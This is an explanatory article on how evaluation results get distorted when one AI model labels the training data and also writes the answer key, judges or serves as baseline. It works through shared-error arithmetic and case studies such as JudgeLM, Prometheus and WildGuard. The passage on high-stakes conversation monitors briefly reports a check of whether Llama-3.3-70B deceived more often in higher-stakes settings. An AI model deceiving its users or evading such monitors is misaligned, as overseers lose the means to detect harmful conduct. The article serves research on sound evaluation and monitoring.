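# Using one frontier model both to label data and as a comparison baseline

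## The jobs one model can hold in a single study

In machine-learning studies, researchers often use the same AI model both to label their data and to serve as the baseline for their own system. For example, a team might need a cheap filter for harmful chat messages and have 50,000 messages but no labels. The team uses a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) to label each message as harmful or safe. It then trains a small classifier, a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, on 40,000 of the labelled messages and tests it on the other 10,000. The team reports that the classifier matches the frontier model and costs far less to run.

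"Matches" could mean two different things. If people relabelled the 10,000 test messages, the classifier and the frontier model made about the same number of mistakes when judged against human labels. If the team kept the frontier model's labels, the frontier model automatically scores 100%, and a high score for the classifier shows that it imitates the frontier model well, but not whether it is good at spotting harm.

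Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They collected 41,944 replies by seven openly downloadable models to about 6,000 prompts, and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, label whether each reply complied with a malicious request. They used these labels for both training (34,946 prompt-reply pairs) and testing (6,998 pairs). Two people checked 1,050 of the pairs. The researchers then trained five safety classifiers and scored them against Gemini's labels. They left Gemini out of the results, where it would have been scored against its own labels.

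A strong model can do five jobs in such studies. It can label the training data, which makes it the annotator model and any model trained on its labels a student model. It can write the answer key (the labels that count as correct when researchers score a test), which is also annotation but has different consequences. It can write the test questions or choose which ones to keep from a larger pool. It can act as the judge model, which scores other models' answers or picks the better of two. It can also be the baseline, the system whose score is compared with the new system's. The team with the 50,000 messages used its frontier model to label the training data and as the baseline, and possibly to write the answer key as well.

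Many papers use "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) for any model that gives verdicts, whatever the verdicts are for, as Mishra and colleagues do for Gemini. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of the practice, distinguishes evaluators, which measure or compare another system's outputs, from annotators, which produce labels for later analysis or training. The same verdicts can still serve both purposes. In tests of hallucination detectors, which flag invented facts in a model's answers, a model or a text-matching formula first labels each answer as hallucinated or not, and researchers then use those labels to rank the detectors. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared such automatic labels with 900 human ones and found that the automatic methods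 disagreed substantially with people and with one another. They conclude that choosing the source of the labels is part of designing the benchmark.

### Agreement, accuracy, win rate and model family

Agreement is how often two labellers give the same label, and accuracy is how often a labeller's labels are true. Since nobody can look up the true labels, papers usually measure accuracy as agreement with a labeller they trust. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), for example, defines accuracy as agreement with its trained annotators. When the trusted labeller is a model, the results table still reports "accuracy", but the figure measures agreement with that model.

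Raw agreement also looks better than it is when one label is rare. Only 3.66% of the pairs in Mishra and colleagues' corpus carry the harmful label, so a labeller that answered "safe" every time would agree with the key on more than 96% of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would bring:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

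In the human check, one person marked 161 of the 1,050 pairs as harmful and Gemini marked 163. Two labellers who used the labels that often, but at random, would agree about 73.9% of the time. The observed figure was 95.4%, which gives a kappa of 0.825, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other on only 92.6% of the pairs. This is the usual argument for letting a model label the rest. (The checked sample holds about four times the corpus's share of harmful replies, so the figure need not carry over to the whole.)

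High agreement does not establish that labels are accurate, especially when people start from a model's draft. For *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well models read relationships between people in videos, GPT-5 drafted the scores and people revised 25.3% of them. In a check on 35 of the 191 videos, the revised scores agreed well with fully human annotation, at a kappa of 0.84. The paper acknowledges that this check cannot distinguish accuracy from anchoring on the draft.

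When answers are free text, researchers often report a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a model's answer is preferred. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes how AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, computes it. For each prompt, a strong model such as GPT-4 chooses between the tested model's answer and a reference model's answer. The win rate is the fraction of prompts on which it chooses the tested model's answer. The reference model is the baseline, and a win rate of 50% means the two models are at parity.

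A model family is a group of related models, normally from one developer, that share training data and methods. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are examples. Models in the same family tend to fail on the same inputs. Mishra and colleagues found 43 prompts to which all three of their Gemma models replied harmfully while no model from another family did. Splitting the jobs between two models from one family may therefore not remove the problem, even though neither model has a double role. *Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands via Soft-Label Bidirectional Anchoring* (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to select material and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro to evaluate it, and acknowledges that shared training data and family biases may still affect the evaluation.

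### Where model labelling and model judging came from

*Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* appeared in December 2022. In March 2023, Gilardi and colleagues published what they believed to be the first systematic evaluation. They gave ChatGPT, trained research assistants and crowd-workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the same written instructions for sorting 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd-workers on average, and it cost less than $0.003 a label, roughly a thirtieth of their price.

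In their tests, two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% to 97% of the time, depending on a randomness setting, while two trained annotators agreed 79% of the time. But consistent labels may repeat the same errors, and on one set of 2023 tweets ChatGPT labeled relevance correctly only 59% of the time.

Researchers began using models as judges because open-ended chat answers have no short key to check against, and human votes are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and asked both GPT-4 and 58 expert-level people which answers were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4 was also one of the six models being compared,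 so the use of one model as both judge and contestant dates back to this paper. Zheng and colleagues suspected that some judges favoured their own answers, though they saw no sign of it in GPT-3.5 and said they had too little data to be sure.

AlpacaEval 2.0 then made the overlap the default. It uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the standard judge, as *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) explains.

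Judging by model has since become ordinary. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that the share using a model as judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when human evaluation stood at 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly validated the judge against people. (Yang and colleagues had language models read the papers, and did check: on whether a paper used a model judge, the models' final answers matched human readers' in 95% of a sample of 110.)

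In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a typical recent case, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests. They used GPT-4o-mini to filter two public datasets, keeping only pairs in which it classed the preferred response as safe and the rejected one as unsafe. GPT-4o-mini also decided which of the trained models' test answers were harmful, so its notion of "safe" shaped both the training data and the evaluation. They trained every method they compared on the same filtered data, so the overlap probably matters more for the absolute harm rates than for the ranking of methods. Other teams combine question-writing with judging. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), for example, uses language models to generate data and to judge. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) calls it increasingly common for one model to write a text and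 score it, and warns that this can happen by accident, through a shared underlying model or a similar prompt.

### Why the jobs fall to one model

A team that wants good labels picks the best labeller it can find, which is often also the strongest competitor on the same task. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, chose their labeller this way, though the model was well below the frontier. They compared several guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, and chose Llama Guard 3 8B because it scored best. It labelled roughly 97,000 training prompts and later served as a baseline for the student models trained on those labels. They did not score the models against its labels because, as they point out, every score would then have measured agreement with Llama Guard.

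The best model for labelling can differ from one kind of label to another. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a chatbot that prompts people to reflect, tested four commercial models on a dozen kinds of label. Claude Sonnet 5 reached a kappa of 0.85 on the label "challenge", where no other model exceeded 0.39, while Grok 4.5 did best on "advice". The audit's rule, set in advance, was to use a model at least as reliable as people for each kind of label, and the cheapest one if several qualified.

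Price has the same effect. At Gilardi and colleagues' 2023 rate, 50,000 labels would cost about $150, against some $4,500 for crowd-workers. Prices for short texts have since fallen much further. Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, paid under $0.70 in total to compare three candidate annotators and have the winner label 11,451 tweets. At the winner's rate, 50,000 tweets would cost about two dollars. Labels at that price make training a student nearly pointless for small collections, but not for very large ones. In *LittleLearner* (2026), labelling cost $0.0066 a text, or about $45.9 million for all 6.95 billion texts in the source collection, so the team trained classifiers on a labelled portion instead.

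Readers also need a bigger system's score, because a student's appeal is that it comes close to a much bigger system at a lower running cost, and they can't check that claim without the score. The annotator is the obvious bigger system to include, but not the only one. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) took some training labels from GPT-4.1 but compared their small classifier with six other guard models, on benchmarks whose main labels were made without GPT-4.1.

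### Whom each overlap favours

Five jobs make ten possible pairs. The table gives the direction expected from the mechanism alone, assuming the rest of the study is done well.

| Jobs the same model holds | Whom the overlap favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels and answer key | The student, over systems trained on other labels | The key rewards the labelling habits the student learned, mistakes included |
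| Training labels and test questions | The student | If the model also wrote the training texts, the test resembles them |
| Training labels and judging | The student | A judge may favour a student trained on its output (preference leakage) |
| Training labels and baseline | Neither, if the key is independent | Training pulls the student towards the baseline's answers, so a near tie is unsurprising |
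| Answer key and test questions | Systems that resemble the model | A flawed question and its flawed answer share a source, so nothing exposes the flaw |
| Answer key and judging | Systems that resemble the model | The judge marks against its own earlier errors |
| Answer key and baseline | The baseline | Its mistakes count as correct, and a rival that avoids them loses points |
| Test questions and judging | Systems that resemble the model | Questions and marks reflect one notion of a good answer |
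| Test questions and baseline | The baseline if it wrote the questions; its rivals if the team removed those it got right | A model's own questions tend to suit it, while filtering keeps the ones it fails |
| Judging and baseline | Usually the baseline | A judge may favour its own answers beyond their quality (self-preference) |

A double role can lower the frontier model's score as well as raise it. A filtered test can push its score well below what it would get on ordinary questions, and judging can lower its score too. Suppose a team trains a student on GPT-4 Turbo's answers and enters it in AlpacaEval 2.0. Self-preference would raise the baseline's score, because GPT-4 Turbo is judging its own text. Preference leakage would raise the student's score, because its text resembles GPT-4 Turbo's. AlpacaEval's makers have warned that the scores may favour models fine-tuned on the judge's outputs.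 Without human votes on the same answers, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

These jobs are harder to separate when related models share them. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a study of software that drafts education plans for individual pupils, GPT-5.4 generated all the interviews for both training and testing. GPT-5.5 drafted the reference annotations, and experts accepted 64.25% of the draft fields unchanged. The authors warn that the annotations may lean towards GPT-5.5's wording, which could favour the student model trained on them and possibly GPT-5.4 as well. If both gain, the measured gap between them could be too wide or too narrow. The authors suggest having people annotate a subset from scratch and measuring the difference.

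## When the annotator's labels are the answer key

If the team with the 50,000 chat messages keeps the frontier model's labels as its answer key, no classifier can score above the frontier model's 100%. The test therefore can't identify a classifier that spots harm better than the frontier model, since a classifier can tie only by copying every mistake in the labels.

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) proves that no search system can score higher than the annotator whose labels are the answer key. Soboroff works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs TREC, a yearly comparison of search systems. For each search, human assessors read documents that the competing systems found and mark the relevant ones. No ranking can score higher than one that lists exactly the marked documents first, so a system loses points for finding a relevant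 document that the assessors missed. The same limit applies whether people or a model wrote the key, and Soboroff attributes "super-human" benchmark scores to measurement error. Using a model's labels adds another problem, because the model, or something built on it, is often one of the systems being scored.

Soboroff adds that a better model released later will score below the old one that wrote the key. This follows for those two models, but the new model won't necessarily score below the other systems, because its rank among them depends on how many of the old model's mistakes it repeats. Soboroff allows an exception for a model that has more information than the systems it grades. If developers have fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on human relevance labels for the searches in the test, its labels can still be used to measure systems that lack that information.

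The distortion can be large. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, took 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and Covid-19. For each excerpt, five crowd-workers chose from a list of 20 themes, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Against these human labels, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.44. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds; 1 is perfect.) Against GPT-4's labels, Llama scored 0.62. GPT-4 would score 1 against its own labels, so using them as the answer key would raise Llama's score by 0.18 but widen the gap between the models from 0.03 to 0.38. The crowd-workers' labels are also an imperfect standard, because their agreement with one another was low to medium, but they give no evidence that GPT-4 was far ahead.

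Having people review the model's labels did little to stop the answer key from favoring that model. When a separate group of crowd-workers saw GPT-4's suggestions before choosing labels, and their majority votes became the key, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Llama's F1 also rose to 0.79 when the workers saw Llama's suggestions. GPT-4's suggestions increased the number of excerpts labeled "basing decisions on data" from 4 to 19. Showing workers the suggestions did not save time.

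### The arithmetic with two labels

The error in a tested model's score depends on three numbers: the annotator's accuracy a, the tested model's accuracy s, and the share c of items that both get wrong. With only two possible labels, such as harmful and safe, two models that are both wrong about an item must have given it the same label. The annotator and the tested model therefore agree on the items both get right and on the items both get wrong.

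At least one of them errs on (1 − a) + (1 − s) − c of the items, where the last term avoids counting the shared errors twice. Both are right on the rest, which comes to a + s − 1 + c. Adding the share that both get wrong gives the score:

agreement = a + s − 1 + 2c

*Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (Wu, Lawhern and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula in terms of error rates and credits it to Platanios and colleagues.

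Suppose the annotator is right 90% of the time. A student model trained on its labels is right 85% of the time and repeats most of the annotator's mistakes, so both are wrong on 8% of the items. A rival model trained without those labels is right 92% of the time, and its errors are independent of the annotator's, so it and the annotator are both wrong on only 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of the items.

| Share of items | Student | Rival |
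|---|---|---|
| Both right | 83% | 82.8% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 0.8% |
| Only the annotator wrong | 2% | 9.2% |
| Only the tested model wrong | 7% | 7.2% |
| **True accuracy** | **85%** | **92%** |
| **Score against the annotator's labels** | **91%** | **83.6%** |

The better system scores more than seven points below the student. It loses 9.2 points on items where it was right and the answer key was wrong, while the student gains 8 points on items where it makes the same errors as the key.

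Subtracting s from the formula gives the error in the score, 2c − (1 − a). The score is too high if the system repeats more than half of the annotator's mistakes, and too low if it repeats fewer. Since c is between zero and 1 − a, the score can be wrong by at most the annotator's error rate, and the gap between two systems by at most twice that. If the annotator is right 99% of the time, its errors therefore can't account for a five-point lead. If it is right 90% of the time, they could account for a 20-point lead, but only if one system repeats all of them and the other repeats none. Better annotators reduce the possible error, but the gaps between good systems may also shrink.

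With two labels, the annotator's errors can flip a ranking only when some systems share more of them than others do. Researchers who use a model's labels as the key often say that its errors affect every system equally. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), whose reference answers come from a language model, says that systematic errors in those answers "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings." This is right if every tested system errs independently of the annotator. The score then simplifies to (1 − a) + (2a − 1)s, which at a = 0.90 is 0.10 + 0.80s. A more accurate system always scores higher, although the gaps shrink by a fifth and a flawless system gets only 90%. In the example, a student whose errors were independent of the annotator's would have scored 78%, safely behind the rival.

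The benchmark's creators looked for signs of wrong reference answers. They reason that at least one frontier model would disagree with a wrong answer and lose marks, and they report that small models outscored frontier ones on fewer than 0.1% of items. This is a sensible check for errors peculiar to the model that wrote the answers, but it can't catch an error that all the frontier models share, because none of them would disagree with the reference.

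### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, on a much larger scale than earlier work. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and calculated how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with the one third expected if both models picked at random among each question's three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

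When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answers more often, even after controlling for company and, where the data permitted, architecture and size. Some of the pairs that agreed most had no obvious connection. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public statement connecting them.

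Random picking is a low baseline for how often models share wrong answers, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people fall for the same ones. Mistakes in the leaderboards' own keys would also inflate the figures. If a key marks the wrong option as correct, two models that both answer correctly count as sharing an error, and the most accurate models would do this most often. Neither point removes the problem for a team that uses a model's labels as its key. When the annotator and the tested model choose the same wrong answer, the tested model's score rises, whatever made that answer tempting.

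With more than two options, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so the formula becomes agreement = a + s − 1 + c(1 + r), where r is the share of jointly wrong items on which the two pick the same wrong answer. With two labels, r is always 1. Kim and colleagues' 60% is the average r on Helm.

They then tested how this affects benchmark scores. For each company on Helm, they took its most accurate model, treated its answers as the key and rescored all the other models. They call this model a judge, but it works exactly like the annotator in this section. Each key inflated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, often most of all for models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. They plot the effect but give no single figure for its size. Weaker models gain because they miss most of the questions that the model supplying the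 key misses, and often choose the same wrong option. Chance matches can't explain the inflation, because if errors were independent and wrong picks random, the key would understate the accuracy of every model that does better than guessing.

How much does it take to reverse a ranking? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, supply the missing piece by splitting shared errors into two parts. In the notation used here:

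c = (1 − a)(1 − s) + ρ√(a(1 − a)s(1 − s))

The first term is the value we would get if the two models' errors were independent, and ρ is the correlation between those errors (0 for independent, 1 for identical). The researchers gave true and false claims to 15 openly downloadable models from five families and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They read each model's verdicts from its text and also through probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) as input. With one kind of probe, the error correlation averaged 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

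With these values in the earlier example, a student from the annotator's model family scores 85.7% and a rival from another family scores 87.8%. The true seven-point gap shrinks to about two, but the better system still scores higher. The student would reach 91% only if its errors had a correlation of about 0.61 with the annotator's. The comparison is rough because Gorbett and colleagues measured only false claims, but it suggests that sharing a model family is seldom enough to overturn a large lead, and that the bigger danger is a student trained to reproduce the annotator's labels.

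The same results suggest that getting labels from another developer's model does little to fix the answer key. Going outside the family lowered the correlation, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Differences in the models' own error rates mattered at least as much. Adding more models to the panel also helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judge models carried about as much information as two independent ones, and that the best single judge did better than the panel's vote. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of automatic judge, and found that the judges agreed with one another more than with human labels. The language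 models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The study couldn't determine whether shared training, over-literal reading or disagreement among the human raters was the cause.

Shared errors are also often in the same direction. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that models consistently gave search results higher relevance scores than they deserved, often with high confidence, and that a passage's length and surface wording could affect the scores. A search system that favours passages with the right words would score well against such an answer key because of the passages' wording rather than their relevance.

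None of this shows up in the score. An agreement rate of 91% depends on three unknowns, which are each model's error rate and how often they are wrong together. Wu and colleagues estimate error rates by comparing many classifiers. Thirteen classifiers give 78 pairwise agreement rates, enough to solve for 13 error rates. But their method assumes independent errors, and that assumption fails when a student has learned from the annotator. Gorbett and colleagues catch some shared errors without labels or that assumption. They ask models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct answers, so the method can't detect the error without knowing which claim is true.

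### GPT-4o's labels in a study of high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used one model to produce both the training labels and the answer key, and were unusually open about it. They wanted a low-compute monitor for conversations, such as those involving medical or investment advice, in which an AI system's output could do serious harm. Their monitor is a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. If that model is already answering the user, the probe can reuse its activations and needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate monitoring model.

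GPT-4o generated or labelled nearly all of the data. It generated pairs of high- and low-stakes situations, wrote messages for them, and rated each message's stakes and its own confidence in that rating from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded messages with middling stakes or low confidence, leaving about 8,000 for training. For testing, they used six existing datasets, including doctors' notes, social media posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o labelled these with the same instructions, and the researchers again dropped the doubtful cases.

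GPT-4o was not one of the baselines, so no method was guaranteed a score of 100%. The baselines were Llama and Gemma models (Gemma is Google's openly downloadable family), some fine-tuned on training data labelled by GPT-4o and others only prompted for a verdict. Any bias in GPT-4o's labels therefore favours the probes and the fine-tuned baselines over the prompted ones, which the labels influenced only through the researchers' choice of the best-scoring prompt.

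The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a random high-stakes conversation a higher score than a random low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best-known version of the probe averaged 0.916 over the six datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic messages generated by GPT-4o. Prompted Llama-3.3-70B did better, though the paper's appendix gives two figures for it, 0.929 and 0.970. With each set to wrongly flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best baseline caught 55%.

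Prompted Llama outscored the probe even though GPT-4o's labels, used as the answer key, should have favoured the probe, so that result is probably sound. The probe overtook prompted Llama after the researchers trained it on a few hundred extra examples from the same datasets as the test, but this result needs more caution because GPT-4o had labelled those examples too. The probe may have learned what conversations in those datasets look like or how GPT-4o labels them, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Only the first would help someone find conversations that really are high-stakes.

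McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the probes may "simply learn to replicate GPT-4o's specific interpretation" of a fuzzy concept, and they offer two responses.

One piece of evidence for GPT-4o's labels is that people tend to agree with them. The paper's main contributors labelled 20 conversations from each of the six datasets, with two people on each conversation. With all scores split into high and low, a person matched GPT-4o 86.7% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 77.6% of the time. This is better evidence than it may look, because if GPT-4o were always right and each person erred independently on 13.3% of items, two people would match 76.9% of the time, close to the observed 77.6%.

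There are reasons to discount the finding that people agreed with GPT-4o more often than with each other. The human annotators were the authors, who had spent months with the concept and chose the instructions that GPT-4o followed. The sample was small, with margins of about 9 and 14 points on the two agreement figures. The researchers had also already removed the conversations that GPT-4o found ambiguous. Every remaining GPT-4o score was at most 3 or at least 8, so a person's score had to be well away from GPT-4o's to fall on the other side of the cutoff at 5, while two people who both scored near 5 could easily disagree. On the full ten-point scale, GPT-4o's advantage nearly vanishes, since two people differed by 1.69 points on average and a person and GPT-4o by 1.57. Agreement was also uneven. On the attempts to provoke harmful replies, many of which depend on cultural knowledge, two people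 matched only 58% of the time and a person matched GPT-4o 75% of the time.

The other reply is that GPT-4o's labels track some dangerous behaviour. The researchers checked whether Llama-3.3-70B deceived more often in conversations that GPT-4o rated as higher-stakes. It did in two sets of tests, but there was no clear link in two others, and in one it deceived less often. They call the results "very unclear". Even a strong link would show only that the labels help predict deception, not that they are right about stakes.

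Results in the appendix also hint that the answer key may penalize a system that interprets "high-stakes" differently from the annotator. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and DeepSeek V3, both strong models at the time, scored 0.960 and 0.958, below prompted Llama's 0.970. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the two models interpret the concept differently and partly because their prompts were tuned less. If so, Claude or DeepSeek may have had the better interpretation in some of the cases where they lost points.

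The more careful design is to let a model label the training data and pay people to label the test data. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), another study of classifiers that read internal activations, did this for one of its two models. Its classifiers were trained to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. GPT-4o mini marked the answers in the training data, and master's students marked those in the test data. The students agreed with GPT-4o mini on 91% to 95% of the items, depending on the dataset. If the students were right, a test that used GPT-4o mini's labels could misstate a classifier's accuracy by five to nine points. For the second model, GPT-4o mini labelled the test data as well, and the paper advises caution about those results.

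### Fine-tuned judges that learned from GPT-4

The clearest older cases come from 2023 and 2024, when several teams trained small judge models as cheap, private replacements for GPT-4. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu et al., 2024) compared four of them. JudgeLM and Prometheus used GPT-4's labels for both training and testing. PandaLM was trained on GPT-3.5's labels but tested on human labels. For Auto-J, the paper lists human labels for both training and testing.

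Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, collected about 105,000 questions, drew pairs of answers from 11 language models and had GPT-4 score each pair and explain its scores. They trained on 100,000 of the questions and tested on the other 5,000. Their largest model, with 33 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-4 about 90% of the time. They concluded that JudgeLM surpassed human agreement, because people in the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues had agreed with one another 82% of the time. But the two numbers measure different things, since JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's verdicts and then tested against GPT-4's verdicts on similar questions, while the people in MT-Bench weren't trained to match each other and judged a different set of answers.

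Zhu and colleagues also claimed that JudgeLM could surpass its teacher, GPT-4, on two tests. The claim has real support on PandaLM's test, which uses human labels. JudgeLM agreed with those labels 75.2% of the time and GPT-4 66.5%. The claim has much less support on JudgeLM's own test. Zhu and colleagues say that they rechecked and relabelled the test questions by hand, but their main results table lists GPT-4's labels as the truth and has a dash in place of GPT-4's own agreement score. They could compare the two models only on consistency, which is how often a judge's verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places. JudgeLM scored 91.4% and GPT-4 85.8%, but consistency, though useful in a judge, doesn't show that its verdicts are correct.

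Huang and colleagues then ran a later version of GPT-4 on the same tests. On JudgeLM's test, it agreed with the earlier GPT-4's labels only 84.2% of the time, less than the roughly 89% that Zhu and colleagues reported for their largest JudgeLM model. So the annotator automatically scores 100% only if its answers are the exact labels in the key. A team that reruns its annotator as a baseline, or moves to a newer version, may get a lower score that looks like a genuine measure of accuracy.

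Prometheus is an even starker example. In its test, judges score each answer, and the results are the correlations between their scores and GPT-4's, with 1 being perfect. Prometheus reached 0.864, while the later GPT-4 reached only 0.742. Taken at face value, these results would suggest that Prometheus, a model with 13 billion parameters, is a better judge than GPT-4.

The small judges fell behind on tests other than their own. The table shows results for the smallest JudgeLM, the 7-billion-parameter version that Huang and colleagues tested.

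| Test | What it contains | JudgeLM-7B | Later GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own | Pairs of answers, labelled by GPT-4 | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM's | Pairs of answers, labelled by people | 68.2% | 75.8% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations with more than one turn | 48.7% | 66.9% |
| LLMBar, natural set | Pairs with one correct answer | 62.0% | 93.5% |
| LLMBar, four adversarial sets | Pairs in which the wrong answer reads better | 23.1% to 46.8% | 64.2% to 76.6% |

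On its own test, JudgeLM is within two points of GPT-4. The gap grows to almost eight points with human labels on a similar task, and to 18 with longer conversations. On the adversarial pairs, JudgeLM scored below 50%, which means it tended to pick the more polished answer even when it was wrong. The other three small judges, including the two that Huang and colleagues list with human-labelled tests, also scored below 50% on every adversarial set.

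Not all of this drop comes from the answer key. The questions and the format also change from row to row, and a small model trained on a single format may fail on another even if its training labels were perfect. Huang and colleagues mainly blame this narrow training, which they say had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. To support this, they trained DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that doesn't write text, to pick the winner directly. On JudgeLM's test it scored 81.3%, about a point below JudgeLM-7B. PandaLM's test changes the least besides the labeller, and there the gap to GPT-4 grew by about six points. That increase is the closest these results come to measuring the effect of using GPT-4's labels as the answer key, though part of it may come from the new questions.

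## Comparing a student with the model that labelled its training data

Suppose the team with the 50,000 chat messages still trains its classifier on the frontier model's labels but pays people to label the 10,000 test messages. The frontier model no longer scores 100% automatically. Its student can now beat it, even though the student learned what counts as harmful from the frontier model, because training copies some of an annotator's mistakes and averages out others.

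### Random and systematic errors

An annotator's error is random here if nothing in the text predicts it. The frontier model might mark one request for a bread recipe as harmful while labelling hundreds of similar requests correctly. A student classifier trained on all of them learns that recipe requests are safe, and classifies the mislabelled one correctly too. An error is systematic if it follows a pattern that the student can learn. If the frontier model marks every question about medication doses as harmful, the student learns that rule, and more labels from the same source reinforce it.

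Averaging removes a lot of random error. Suppose an annotator has an independent 30% chance of mislabelling each message in a group of similar ones. The majority label among 15 messages is wrong only 5% of the time, and among 101 messages it is almost never wrong. Fitting one rule to many examples has much the same effect, though a classifier doesn't take votes. The effect disappears if the student memorises its training labels one by one, which large networks can do.

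Asking the annotator the same question twice doesn't show which kind of error it has made. A model run without randomness would mislabel the bread recipe every time, but a student could still average the error out because the model doesn't make the same mistake on other recipes.

Suppose an annotator labels 90% of messages correctly and mislabels 6% through random error and 4% through systematic error. A student trained on its labels repeats the systematic errors, avoids the random ones, and mislabels another 2% of all messages, which the annotator labelled correctly.

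| Share of test items | Annotator | Student | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Right | Right | Yes |
| 6% | Wrong (random) | Right | No |
| 4% | Wrong (systematic) | Wrong | Yes |
| 2% | Right | Wrong | No |
| **Accuracy against human labels** | **90%** | **94%** | |
| **Score against the annotator's labels** | **100%** | **92%** | |

The student scores four points higher than the annotator against human labels, but eight points lower against the annotator's own labels. The agreement formula from the previous section gives the same eight-point gap.

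A student outperforms its annotator whenever it removes more errors than it adds. Even a student that added none would reach only 96% here, because nothing in its training data shows that the systematic labels are wrong. Only outside information could raise that limit, such as human labels or something the student learned before this training. Real errors aren't marked as systematic or not, but a team with a human-labelled test set can count how many of the annotator's mistakes the student repeats, which is four in ten in the example.

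### WildGuard against GPT-4

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, compared a student with its annotator using human labels. Their classifier, WildGuard, decides whether a user's prompt is harmful, whether a model's response is harmful, and whether the response refuses the request. They built it from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained it on 86,759 examples.

GPT-4 helped produce most of WildGuard's training data. It wrote many of the prompts and some of the responses, and it labelled the responses that open models had written. The researchers recategorised any item whose GPT-4 label didn't match the intended one. They then used GPT-4 as the main baseline. WildGuard is only partly GPT-4's student, however, because some labels came from the category a prompt was written to fit, and others from OpenAI's separate moderation service.

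To check GPT-4's labels, the researchers sampled 500 items and had people label them. GPT-4 matched the human majority vote on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal.

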